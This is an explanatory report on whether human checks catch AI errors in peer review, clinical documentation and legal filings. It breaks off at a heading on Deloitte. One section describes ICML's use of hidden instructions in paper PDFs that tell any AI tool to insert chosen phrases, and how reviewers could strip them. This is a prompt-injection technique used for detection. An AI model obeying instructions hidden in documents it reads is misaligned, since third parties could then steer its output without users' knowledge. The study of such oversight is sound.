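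ICLR therefore used detectors only to decide which papers its organisers should examine, and required concrete evidence before acting. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, relied more heavily on detection. It rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) after an analysis with the detector Pangram, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The percentage implies about 967 submissions, so if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, it would have misjudged fewer than ten. That is a small share of the 178, but those papers could have been rejected unfairly.

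As with newspaper articles, even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the text, not whether anyone had checked it.

### Should authors have to disclose polishing?

Many researchers think authors should not have to disclose AI help with language. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) summarises a proposal by David Resnik and Hosseini to require disclosure only when AI use is "intentional and substantial", meaning that it affects the conclusions or directly shapes the text. Disclosing AI editing would be optional. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey broadly agreed. On a five-point scale, they rated the need for disclosure at 4.02 for synthetic data and below 2.5 for readability edits.

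Disclosure rules may also be unfair, because an author who discloses AI translation or editing may reveal that they are not a native English speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that this could feed reviewers' biases. Fear of harsher scrutiny may be one reason so few authors disclose anything, according to He and Bu.

Alex Glynn, as reported by Bradford, argues that exempting "light editing" makes the rules ambiguous because the term has no clear boundary. A chatbot asked to improve a paragraph may change a claim as well as the grammar. But a rule that covers even comma corrections produces thousands of statements about grammar, from which readers learn almost nothing about whether the findings are sound.

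The exemption is risky if authors take it to mean that minor uses need no checking. The same survey respondents thought authors rarely need to disclose using AI to format references. Yet Naddaf and Quill describe this formatting as one way false references get into papers, when a hurried author asks a chatbot to tidy the bibliography and does not notice that it has reworded titles or added entries.

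## Do peer reviewers obey limits on AI use?

Many peer reviewers, the researchers who judge papers before publication, use AI in ways their conference forbids, and organisers catch only a few of them. The best evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A hidden test flagged 1.5% of the reviews written under a ban on AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under that ban said they had used AI.

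Conferences want a peer reviewer's own judgement, so their rules have to limit what AI does before the reviewer has formed a view. A lawyer, by contrast, may check a brief after AI has drafted it.

### Why conferences want a human opinion

In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, ICML organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) wrote that their top priority was to keep reviewers from delegating the evaluation of papers to large language models (LLMs). Some senior researchers had warned them that delegated reviews are worse and make authors trust the review process less. Others thought a complete ban was unrealistic.

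*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) recounts the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging whether an AI-written review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. If that is right, a person who skims an AI review and approves it adds almost nothing.

Human reviews aren't necessarily careful, though. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted in a paper.

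### The two policies

The organisers surveyed past reviewers, but only 74 answered. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive rule, so ICML adopted both.

Policy A bans AI at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Policy B lets reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they have written. They may not ask it to assess the paper's quality, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. Under both policies, ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything they submit.

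Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Authors who insisted on it and also served as reviewers had to accept it themselves. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16% chose A, 34% chose B and 50% would accept either. The organisers say that nobody who strongly preferred B had to follow A. But according to Kim and colleagues, they assigned 486 late recruits to Policy A without asking for a preference. In all, about 63% of reviewers, roughly 11,000 people, worked under Policy A's ban.

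Most of the reviewers this rule covered had chosen it or agreed to it, so getting them to follow it should have been easy. The review form also required each reviewer to affirm that they had "strictly followed" their assigned policy, and that breaking it could lead to the rejection of their own papers.

### What the hidden marks caught

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML tested whether reviewers obeyed its limits on AI use. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI tool to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit both phrases without noticing. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction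 more than 80% of the time.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage is that the risk of a false accusation doesn't depend on how people write, because it checks for randomly chosen phrases. A detector that looks for an AI-like style may repeatedly accuse someone who happens to write that way. ICML's organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the Policy A reviews at 1 in 10,000. Someone also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

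The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers by 398 of the 506, who had to review in order to submit their own work.

The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, including those written under Policy B. Kim and colleagues put the number of Policy A reviews at roughly 53,000, so the 795 were about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. The test caught about 4.5% of Policy A reviewers.

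Both figures are minimums. If AI tools followed the instruction 80% of the time, the share of reviews pasted straight from a chatbot would be closer to 1.9%. That estimate still excludes reviewers who rewrote the AI's text, removed the hidden instruction or only asked the chatbot for an assessment of the paper. The organisers acknowledge that the trick was easy to get around and was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. They suggest it may have caught only the most careless cases.

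Only a tenth of the people caught had more than half of their reviews flagged. Policy A reviewers wrote about five reviews each on average. Someone who pasted all five from a model that included the phrases 80% of the time would have had at least three flagged in about 94% of cases. Most of the others caught had therefore probably used AI for only some of their reviews, or edited its text enough to remove the phrases.

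### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026, after the decisions were out, Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them. Of 732 respondents who had reviewed under Policy A, 165 reported using AI. Of 425 under Policy B, 155 reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbids. The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text.

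| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | 1.5% of reviews | 2.9% of reviews | The review contains text from an AI tool that read the PDF; a clear breach only under A |
| Survey | 22.5% of reviewers | 36.5% of reviewers | The reviewer admits a forbidden use |
| Pangram | 52% of reviews | 65% of reviews | AI probably wrote or altered some of the text; not necessarily a breach |

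The survey figure for Policy A seems the best estimate of how many reviewers broke the ban, but it is rough. Fewer than one in ten invited reviewers responded. ICML excluded the reviewers it had already caught, which would make the figure too low. Reviewers who had won awards for their work were overrepresented, but adjusting for this changed the result only slightly, to 23.3%.

If the 22.5% rate holds for all Policy A reviewers, about 2,500 people broke the ban, five times as many as ICML caught. All of them would have had to tick the box saying they had complied. The survey asked about the whole review process, so some may have ticked the box truthfully and used AI later, while discussing the paper. Even so, the survey measures false attestation more directly than anything available for courts or newsrooms.

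Respondents who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Uncertainty is a better excuse under Policy B, which, for example, neither allows nor forbids having AI check a paper's technical correctness, as 41% of its reviewers did. Policy A leaves much less room for doubt, although about 10% of reviewers surveyed could not say which policy they had been under.

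### Did the ban change anything?

ICML also ran a randomised experiment. The organisers took reviewers who would accept either policy, and whose papers allowed both, and randomly assigned 1,008 to Policy A (the ban) and 912 to Policy B. The Pangram figures in the table come from these two groups. Pangram classified 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under Policy B. The ban therefore reduced AI use by about 13 percentage points, but about half of the reviews written under it still showed signs of AI.

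Some of those reviewers may have obeyed the rule, because Policy A tolerates inadvertent AI use through grammar checkers. Pangram is unlikely to have mistaken much purely human writing for AI. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested it on reviews from before ChatGPT, and it flagged none. Those reviews might have been in Pangram's training data, so the test may somewhat understate how often it flags human writing.

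The choice of policy made almost no difference to papers' acceptance rates or scores. ICML moved a random 10% of the papers that allowed Policy B to Policy A. It accepted 27.0% of those and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were almost identical. Reviews of the Policy B papers were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated those reviews very slightly higher. This doesn't show that handing the whole review to AI is harmless, because Policy B forbids that and many reviewers under both policies broke the rules.

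The experiment tested the policies but not the penalties, because ICML announced the rejections in March 2026, after reviewers had written the flagged reviews. No published study appears to show whether the penalties changed what reviewers did next. Using hidden marks again in 2027 wouldn't settle this, because fewer flagged reviews could mean that fewer people were pasting AI reviews or that more had learned to remove the marks. Some survey respondents already called the method obsolete. Repeating the anonymous survey would be more informative.

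### A disclosure rule instead of a ban

For its 2026 conference, ICLR let reviewers use AI but required them to disclose it. Emi, whose company makes Pangram, ran it on the reviews and estimated that AI had fully generated 15,899 of them, or 21%. More than half showed some AI involvement.

The 21% estimate may be too high. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of human-written reviews as AI-generated after a language model had only polished them. But even if reviewers had used AI to polish all the reviews they wrote themselves, the true share of AI-generated reviews would still be about 19%. Reviews that AI expanded from a reviewer's main points are a bigger source of uncertainty, because detectors may also count them as fully AI-generated.

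*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) offers some support for Pangram's labels. It reports 58 cases in which ICLR authors publicly accused a reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review, and Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. The accusations and the labels may not be entirely independent, because Pangram's results were online and authors could have looked them up before complaining.

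The 21% figure doesn't measure how many reviewers broke ICLR's rule, because neither Emi nor ICLR's retrospective reports how many disclosed their AI use. Comparing it with ICML's 1.5% doesn't show that bans work better either, because a style detector picks up far more AI use than hidden phrases do. The closest comparison is the share of reviews that tested positive for any sign of AI in the text, which was about half at both conferences.

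ICLR ran two detectors on every review and alerted the area chair when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chair treated the alert as one possible sign of a poor review. ICLR did not punish AI use as such, but reviewers who repeatedly submitted poor reviews were to lose their place in the pool.

For the next conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review to hand in their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the AI. Area chairs could then see whether the opinions came from the person or the chatbot. A reviewer could still cheat by having AI write the "original" too, but that takes more effort than leaving a disclosure box blank.

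### Were ICML's penalties fair?

ICML's response was harshest on co-authors, who lost papers because of a colleague's conduct. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that breaking the AI policy could lead to the rejection of everything a reviewer had submitted. The organisers also stressed that the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule. That is a good reason to penalise the reviewers but a weaker reason to penalise their co-authors, who could not see in ICML's system which policy a colleague was under. Rule 11 similarly holds a law firm responsible for its lawyers' filings, but a firm can supervise its lawyers.

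Another complaint is that the organisers deceived reviewers with a trick that ICML forbids authors to use. The ethics rules ban hidden text intended to manipulate AI tools, for instance to win a favourable review. The organisers used hidden text to ask the AI for two harmless phrases, not to push it towards a verdict, and they say the instruction was widely known. This seems an adequate defence for Policy A, since the instruction would not have affected anyone who kept the promise. The defence seems weaker for Policy B, whose reviewers could have picked up one of the phrases while using AI legitimately.

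Critics can also object that ICML punished the use of AI without assessing whether the reviews were good. The organisers acknowledge that they didn't judge quality or intentions, and say they were enforcing an agreement that trust in the process depends on. Many survey respondents would rather hold reviewers accountable for the reviews they sign, however they produced them. ICLR's approach is closer to this and probably addresses what authors care about most. But it requires an area chair to assess each suspicious review, whereas ICML only had to confirm that a review contained two phrases.

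### Matching the evidence to the rule

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia's September 2026 proposal, *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, starts from the fact that most detectors don't check whether a reviewer broke the rules. It compares two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has AI correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other writes every word of the review but pastes the confidential paper into a public chatbot, which most conferences forbid. A detector would be more likely to flag the first reviewer.

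They propose that a conference first specify which uses of AI it permits for each role and task, and decide how many false accusations it will tolerate. It would then assess whether the evidence fits a permitted way of working better than a forbidden one, and report how uncertain the answer is.

That last number matters because most people may be innocent. In the paper's example, a conference receives 20,000 submissions and uses a detector that catches 80% of rule-breakers and flags 1% of everyone else. If 5% of authors broke the rule, it flags 800 guilty authors and 190 innocent ones. If only 1% did, it flags 160 guilty authors and 198 innocent ones, so most of those flagged are innocent.

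ICML's hidden marks fit this framework well for Policy A, because the rule banned all deliberate AI use, the marks showed AI use directly, and false accusations were extremely unlikely. They prove little under Policy B, because it lets reviewers upload the paper and polish their text with AI. A style detector would do no better. If reviewers had legitimately polished half of the roughly 34,000 Policy B reviews, the 3.1% error rate that Saha and colleagues measured would produce more than 500 false accusations.

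Enforcing a rule like Policy B therefore requires evidence of how the reviewer worked. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest detailed disclosures, records from an approved AI tool and a way for accused reviewers to contest a finding. They note that NeurIPS 2026 already lets reviewers use only an AI tool it has approved, and only for certain papers. They reject logging reviewers' keystrokes as too invasive, and warn that people will disclose less if they think disclosure invites scrutiny.

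The proposed framework has not been tested at a conference. Its records would have gaps, because an approved tool's log cannot show whether a reviewer first asked a different chatbot for an opinion.

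## Does a clinician's signature mean the AI draft was checked?

A clinician's signature shows who is responsible for an AI-drafted text but is weak evidence that anyone compared the text with a source. In one experiment, primary care doctors failed to fix about two-thirds of the faulty AI replies they reviewed. In a California pilot, doctors left about one in seven AI-drafted visit notes unchanged. Many of those notes were probably fine, but the edit records can't show which ones a doctor had checked.

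### Two sign-off rules

Two sign-off rules are common in clinics. A clinician must approve a software-drafted reply to a patient's message before it goes out, and must review and sign a visit note drafted by an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes it up).

Hospitals and doctors often state these rules briefly. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system that has tested AI-drafted replies, writes on its news page that the tool could lighten doctors' load "as long as human providers review AI drafts before they are sent". In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who tried a scribe in their clinic write of notes that "the clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed." Neither statement is a formal policy, and neither specifies what the clinician should compare the draft with, but both match the usual arrangement. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith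 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies and found that researchers generally treat AI-generated notes as drafts for a clinician to approve.

Ontario already has guidelines on the manual review of AI-generated notes, but its auditor general also wants the software to make doctors attest that they have reviewed each note, according to a CBC News story reposted by Boolokam about the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Of 20 AI scribes, 12 recorded incorrect information, such as the wrong drug, and 17 missed key details about patients' mental health. Some physicians objected that these results ignored the review that doctors carry out afterwards, but the strength of that objection depends on how well doctors review the notes.

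Checking a reply also differs from checking a visit note. A clinician can read the patient's message next to the draft reply, but a visit note has to match a conversation that is already over. The clinician can compare the note with a recording, if the product keeps one, or with memory. O'Kane and colleagues point out that products differ in whether they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion helps protect patients' privacy, but it often leaves the clinician's memory as the only source.

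### Four faulty replies

The most direct test of message review is a 2025 study by Joshua Biro and colleagues. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani, reports that 20 primary care physicians received 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, edited each draft as they saw fit, and then "sent" it. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

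Four of the 18 drafts contained a fault. One misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to convey the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four faults, and 15 missed the diabetic emergency. Only one physician dealt with all four. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

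Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people per draft, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each fault, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the reply and still left the fault in place. Their edits would have looked like evidence of review in a hospital's records.

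In a survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI drafts, and 15 called them safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

The study is small, so when 13 of 20 physicians miss a fault, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians couldn't draw on any knowledge of them, and a missed fault would harm no one. But a physician working through real messages at the end of a clinic might do worse. The researchers also counted any fault left in the reply as missed, even if a physician had noticed the misspelling and let it go.

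The bigger limitation is that all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts. Some might have overlooked the diabetic emergency even if they had written the reply from scratch, so the study can't show how many misses the drafts caused. It does show that requiring approval did not stop most of the faults, including the two most dangerous ones.

### How staff use drafts in practice

Hospital software records what staff do with AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Soumik Mandal and colleagues, 2025) uses these audit logs to study 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted an answer to every incoming message, including the 80% that got no response. Staff could start from the draft, a blank reply or their usual reply screen, and they chose "Start with Draft" 19.4%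 of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

The low rate of use suggests that staff didn't simply accept whatever the software offered, but it doesn't measure how often they checked the drafts. A nurse who starts from a draft may compare every sentence with the patient's record or send it after a glance. Rejecting a draft doesn't mean that anyone found an error, either. Staff tended to prefer concise, informative drafts, so they probably rejected some accurate ones for being too long.

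*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other live pilots also used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how this editing takes time. In Biro's simulation, by contrast, many physicians sent faulty drafts unedited. People may be more careful with real patients, or the faulty drafts may have read more smoothly than the ones in the early pilots.

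The most detailed figures for visit notes come from a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of these notes (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

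Those 960 notes are an eighth of the total, and they aren't a random sample, because technical problems determined which ones they were. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe early, so they may edit differently from their colleagues.

### What an edit shows

Like other AI drafts, a note may go unedited because it was good or because the doctor didn't read it. In the same pilot, physicians rated the quality of 356 drafts and reported no concerns about 68% of them, so a doctor could have checked many of the unedited notes and found nothing to change.

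Heavy editing is no better as a guide. The pilot's ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. Yet they gave a perfect safety score to at least three-quarters of the drafts they rated. The pilot included only three of these doctors, and the editing figure covers 21 of their notes, but it seems unlikely that they were mainly correcting mistakes.

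Clinicians also edit AI drafts for reasons other than accuracy. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at a California health system who used an AI scribe. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as misheard words or a spouse's illness recorded as the patient's. But 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note shorter or more professional. A doctor can therefore spend several minutes editing a note for billing and style without checking its facts.

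*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), by the same team, coded 713 actual edits in 200 notes. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40.0% of the edits and medication in 27.3%, while changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. These figures don't necessarily contradict the team's other findings, because adding a test result to satisfy an insurer would count as a change to clinical content, and the coding scheme had no category for shortening. The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show what they overlooked in the notes they left unchanged.

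Asking doctors directly doesn't resolve this. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used scribes. 32% said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. A doctor who reports few errors may have a good scribe or may be missing many of its errors, and can't tell which.

Edit rates could still be useful for following one doctor over time. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the share of unedited notes as a sign of changing vigilance. If a doctor who used to change 10% of the words now changes 1%, the hospital has reason to look at some of that doctor's notes. The scribe may have improved, so the hospital would need to compare the notes with another source before drawing a conclusion.

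### Reviews that caught errors

Review can catch errors, especially descriptions of things that plainly didn't happen. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the description, and the least experienced left it in.

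With only one error and six reviewers, the true detection rate for such an error could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The physicians also knew the records better than they would in a normal shift, because earlier in the experiment they had written their own notes on the same 50 cases without AI.

Editing made the notes more concise but not more accurate overall. Independent physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the AI drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited notes (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5). This difference disappeared in an analysis of only the first set of ratings for each case.

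A larger study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), predates AI scribes. It followed 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

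| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but they don't mention the transcriptionists, who accounted for about 96% of the reduction in the number of errors. Transcriptionists worked from the recording and their only job was to correct the text, a role that the usual AI-scribe workflow doesn't include.

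The physicians cut the remaining 41 errors to 21. They had a harder task, because the transcriptionists had already removed most of the obvious mistakes. But some physicians apparently did not read the notes at all closely. Transcriptionists marked inaudible words with a row of question marks for the physician to replace, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks, which a physician could have noticed without the recording. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

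Delay may have made the review harder. Physicians took a median of more than 23 hours to sign the text after receiving it, and one note went unsigned for 146 days. A physician who signs that late can still check whether the note makes sense, but probably can't remember enough to tell whether it is accurate.

### Errors that leave no trace

Researchers often argue that omissions are harder to catch than insertions. An insertion is on the page, so a reader can ask whether it happened. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on recorded and scripted consultations and found that two of them had written up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. A doctor who reads such an entry should know at once that it is wrong.

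Omissions are hard to spot because a note can still read well without the missing detail. If a patient mentions breathlessness and the scribe leaves it out, the doctor has to remember that part of the conversation without relying on the note. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) uses this example and warns that the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it.

Omissions are also common. In a simulation with two scribes, Biro and Ratwani's team found 127 errors across 44 draft notes, and omissions were the most frequent type. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated and hallucinations in 11.5%. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits but 23.1% in their own. Much of this difference probably comes from disagreement about what a note should contain, since a good note leaves out most of what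 people say.

The Seoul experiment had this problem. The AI drafts contained six omissions, but 21 of 36 notes that the six physicians had written by hand left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this to mean that the missing items were not very important. However, a reviewer who would not have recorded a fact is also unlikely to notice its absence. The researchers did not report whether the physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts.

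Software that checks notes has the same difficulty, but worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one version had a single error. Language models scored each version against the transcript of the consultation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a sound note from one with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The model got better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of them.

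The improvement supports the explanation that "is anything missing?" is a bad question because it gives the reviewer nothing in particular to look for. A doctor might benefit from the same method, writing down the three or four facts that matter before opening the draft and then looking for each one. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI scribes.

Some evidence suggests that people may not find omissions especially hard to catch. Fox and colleagues note that physicians in a study by Biro's team caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and suggest that the extra difficulty with omissions may be specific to machines. Physicians in the message experiment also missed the misspelled medicine about as often as they missed the diabetic emergency. But they could have caught that omission by comparing the draft with the patient's message, which described the symptoms, so the result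 doesn't show how well a doctor would catch one by comparing a note with memory.

The dictation study suggests that whether a doctor catches an error may depend more on whether the text still makes sense than on whether the error adds or removes something. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, nonsensical substitutions fell by 61%, from 31 to 12. Missing words fell by only 24% and added words by 18%. A doctor will notice a phrase that makes no sense, but an added "no" can reverse a finding in a sentence that still reads normally.

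AI scribes sometimes make obvious errors. The Dutch-language scribe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plant care". After a patient described their cancer treatment to the cardiologist, the scribe also wrote a line advising the patient to continue chemotherapy. The cardiologists caught both errors, but a busy doctor could easily miss the second because it looks like something a doctor would write.

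### Errors in signed notes

No published study appears to have counted the errors left in AI-scribed notes after a clinician signed them. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, but these were drafts that no clinician had reviewed. Their figure also depends on how strictly the reviewing software judged each suspected error. When only the instruction changed, the software confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

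In the UC Davis ratings, physicians found an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3% of drafts, or 53 in every 1,000. If signing physicians caught half of those, as in the dictation study, about 27 would remain in the signed record. If they caught a third, as in the message experiment, about 35 would. These are rough illustrations, because the detection rates come from different tasks. The 5.3% also excludes any serious error that the rating physicians missed.

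Sorin and Klang stress that such errors can spread. A later note may copy the wrong dose, a referral may include it in a summary, and another AI tool may use it as input. Sorin and Klang want researchers to trace errors from the visit, through the draft and the signed note, to what clinicians do next.

Researchers could use the dictation study's method for the first part of this. They would independently transcribe a random sample of consultations, then compare both the AI draft and the signed note with the transcript. The difference between the two error counts would show how much the clinician's review had reduced errors. Hospitals would need patients' consent to keep the recordings long enough for this, and keeping them conflicts with the preference for automatic deletion.

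## Do company sign-off policies catch AI errors?

Company sign-off policies catch some AI errors, but outsiders can't tell how many, because companies rarely announce mistakes they fixed in time. Public failures are more useful for showing how the policies break down. Two large law firms and the consultancy Deloitte had all told staff to check AI output, but staff still missed invented citations. In each case, someone outside the company found the errors.

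### Three lawyers and no check

In July 2025, a federal judge removed Butler Snow lawyers from an Alabama prison case. Two years earlier, the firm had warned all its lawyers that chatbots can produce convincing but false research. It required them to get written permission before using one for research and to check the results fully by traditional methods.

Matthew Reeves, a partner, knew about this policy and ignored it. He asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two routine points and added the citations it gave him to two motions that his colleague William Cranford had drafted. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama lists five false citations in the motions.

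Cranford read Reeves's edits for grammar and typos, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name was also on both motions, did not read the first. He scanned the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes, focusing on the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed it.

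Lunsford explained that in his group, whoever adds a citation is expected to have checked it. This is efficient when senior lawyers copy citations from their own earlier briefs, as he said they usually did. But it meant that only one of the three lawyers named on the filing was expected to check each citation, and Reeves had skipped that check. Sethi's firm, in the Ninth Circuit case, had the same problem, except that its senior lawyers relied on junior writers to check the citations.

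The judge sanctioned all three lawyers but not the firm, which she found had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. The firm's policy still had a gap, because its rules on checking AI research applied only to lawyers who knew they were handling it. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

Butler Snow promised a new procedure that would close this gap if followed. Before the firm files anything in court, someone must confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, wherever it came from. The firm also said it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. Its outline of the procedure does not specify who does the check or whether they record it.

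The firm also paid another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to look for more false citations. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from the team's federal cases in Alabama and on appeal since April 2023. They found no more fabrications, so about 0.6% of the team's filings contained a fabricated citation.

That figure makes the policy look more effective than it was, because most of those filings probably involved no chatbot. All five lawyers the judge questioned declared that they had never used a public chatbot to find citations for a court, except for Reeves in these two motions. If that is true, these lawyers' work needed the policy's check on chatbot research only twice, and the check failed both times.

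### A second review that missed the errors

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, had stricter controls. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge for errors in the motion, including AI hallucinations. His letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), describes the firm's policies in unusual detail.

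Before getting access to AI tools, the firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules, which told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to "independently check all answers, case citations, and other information" from an AI program. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow these rules, Dietderich wrote. The firm also had a general process for reviewing legal citations, which should have caught the errors even if nobody knew AI had been used. It missed them and other mistakes that people seem to have made.

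The letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many corrections change page or volume numbers, while others replace quoted words. Dietderich did not separate the AI's errors from the humans', so we can't tell from the list how many hallucinations the reviewers missed. But in other documents from the same case, the firm also found errors that it did not attribute to AI, such as wrong paragraph references and a confusion between two legal provisions, so its citation review was evidently missing other mistakes too.

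The firm verified that lawyers had completed the training, the only compliance record Dietderich mentioned. That record shows who has learned the rule, but to find out whether anyone follows it, a firm needs evidence about individual documents, such as which cases the reviewer opened.

Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner had pointed out the errors. Earlier in 2026, lawyers from Boies Schiller had themselves apologised for failing to catch hallucinated content that another firm's lawyer had put in a joint filing, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Two incidents prove little, but lawyers plausibly catch more errors in an opponent's filings than in their own side's, because they have more to gain from finding an opponent's false citation than from delaying their own side's filing to look for one.

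Large firms keep appearing in cases involving AI errors. In May 2026, the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the English solicitors' regulator, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). But most firms in Pfefferkorn's sample of US cases were small. Large firms' policies may help explain this, but so may their extra staff and better research tools.

### Deloitte's two explanations

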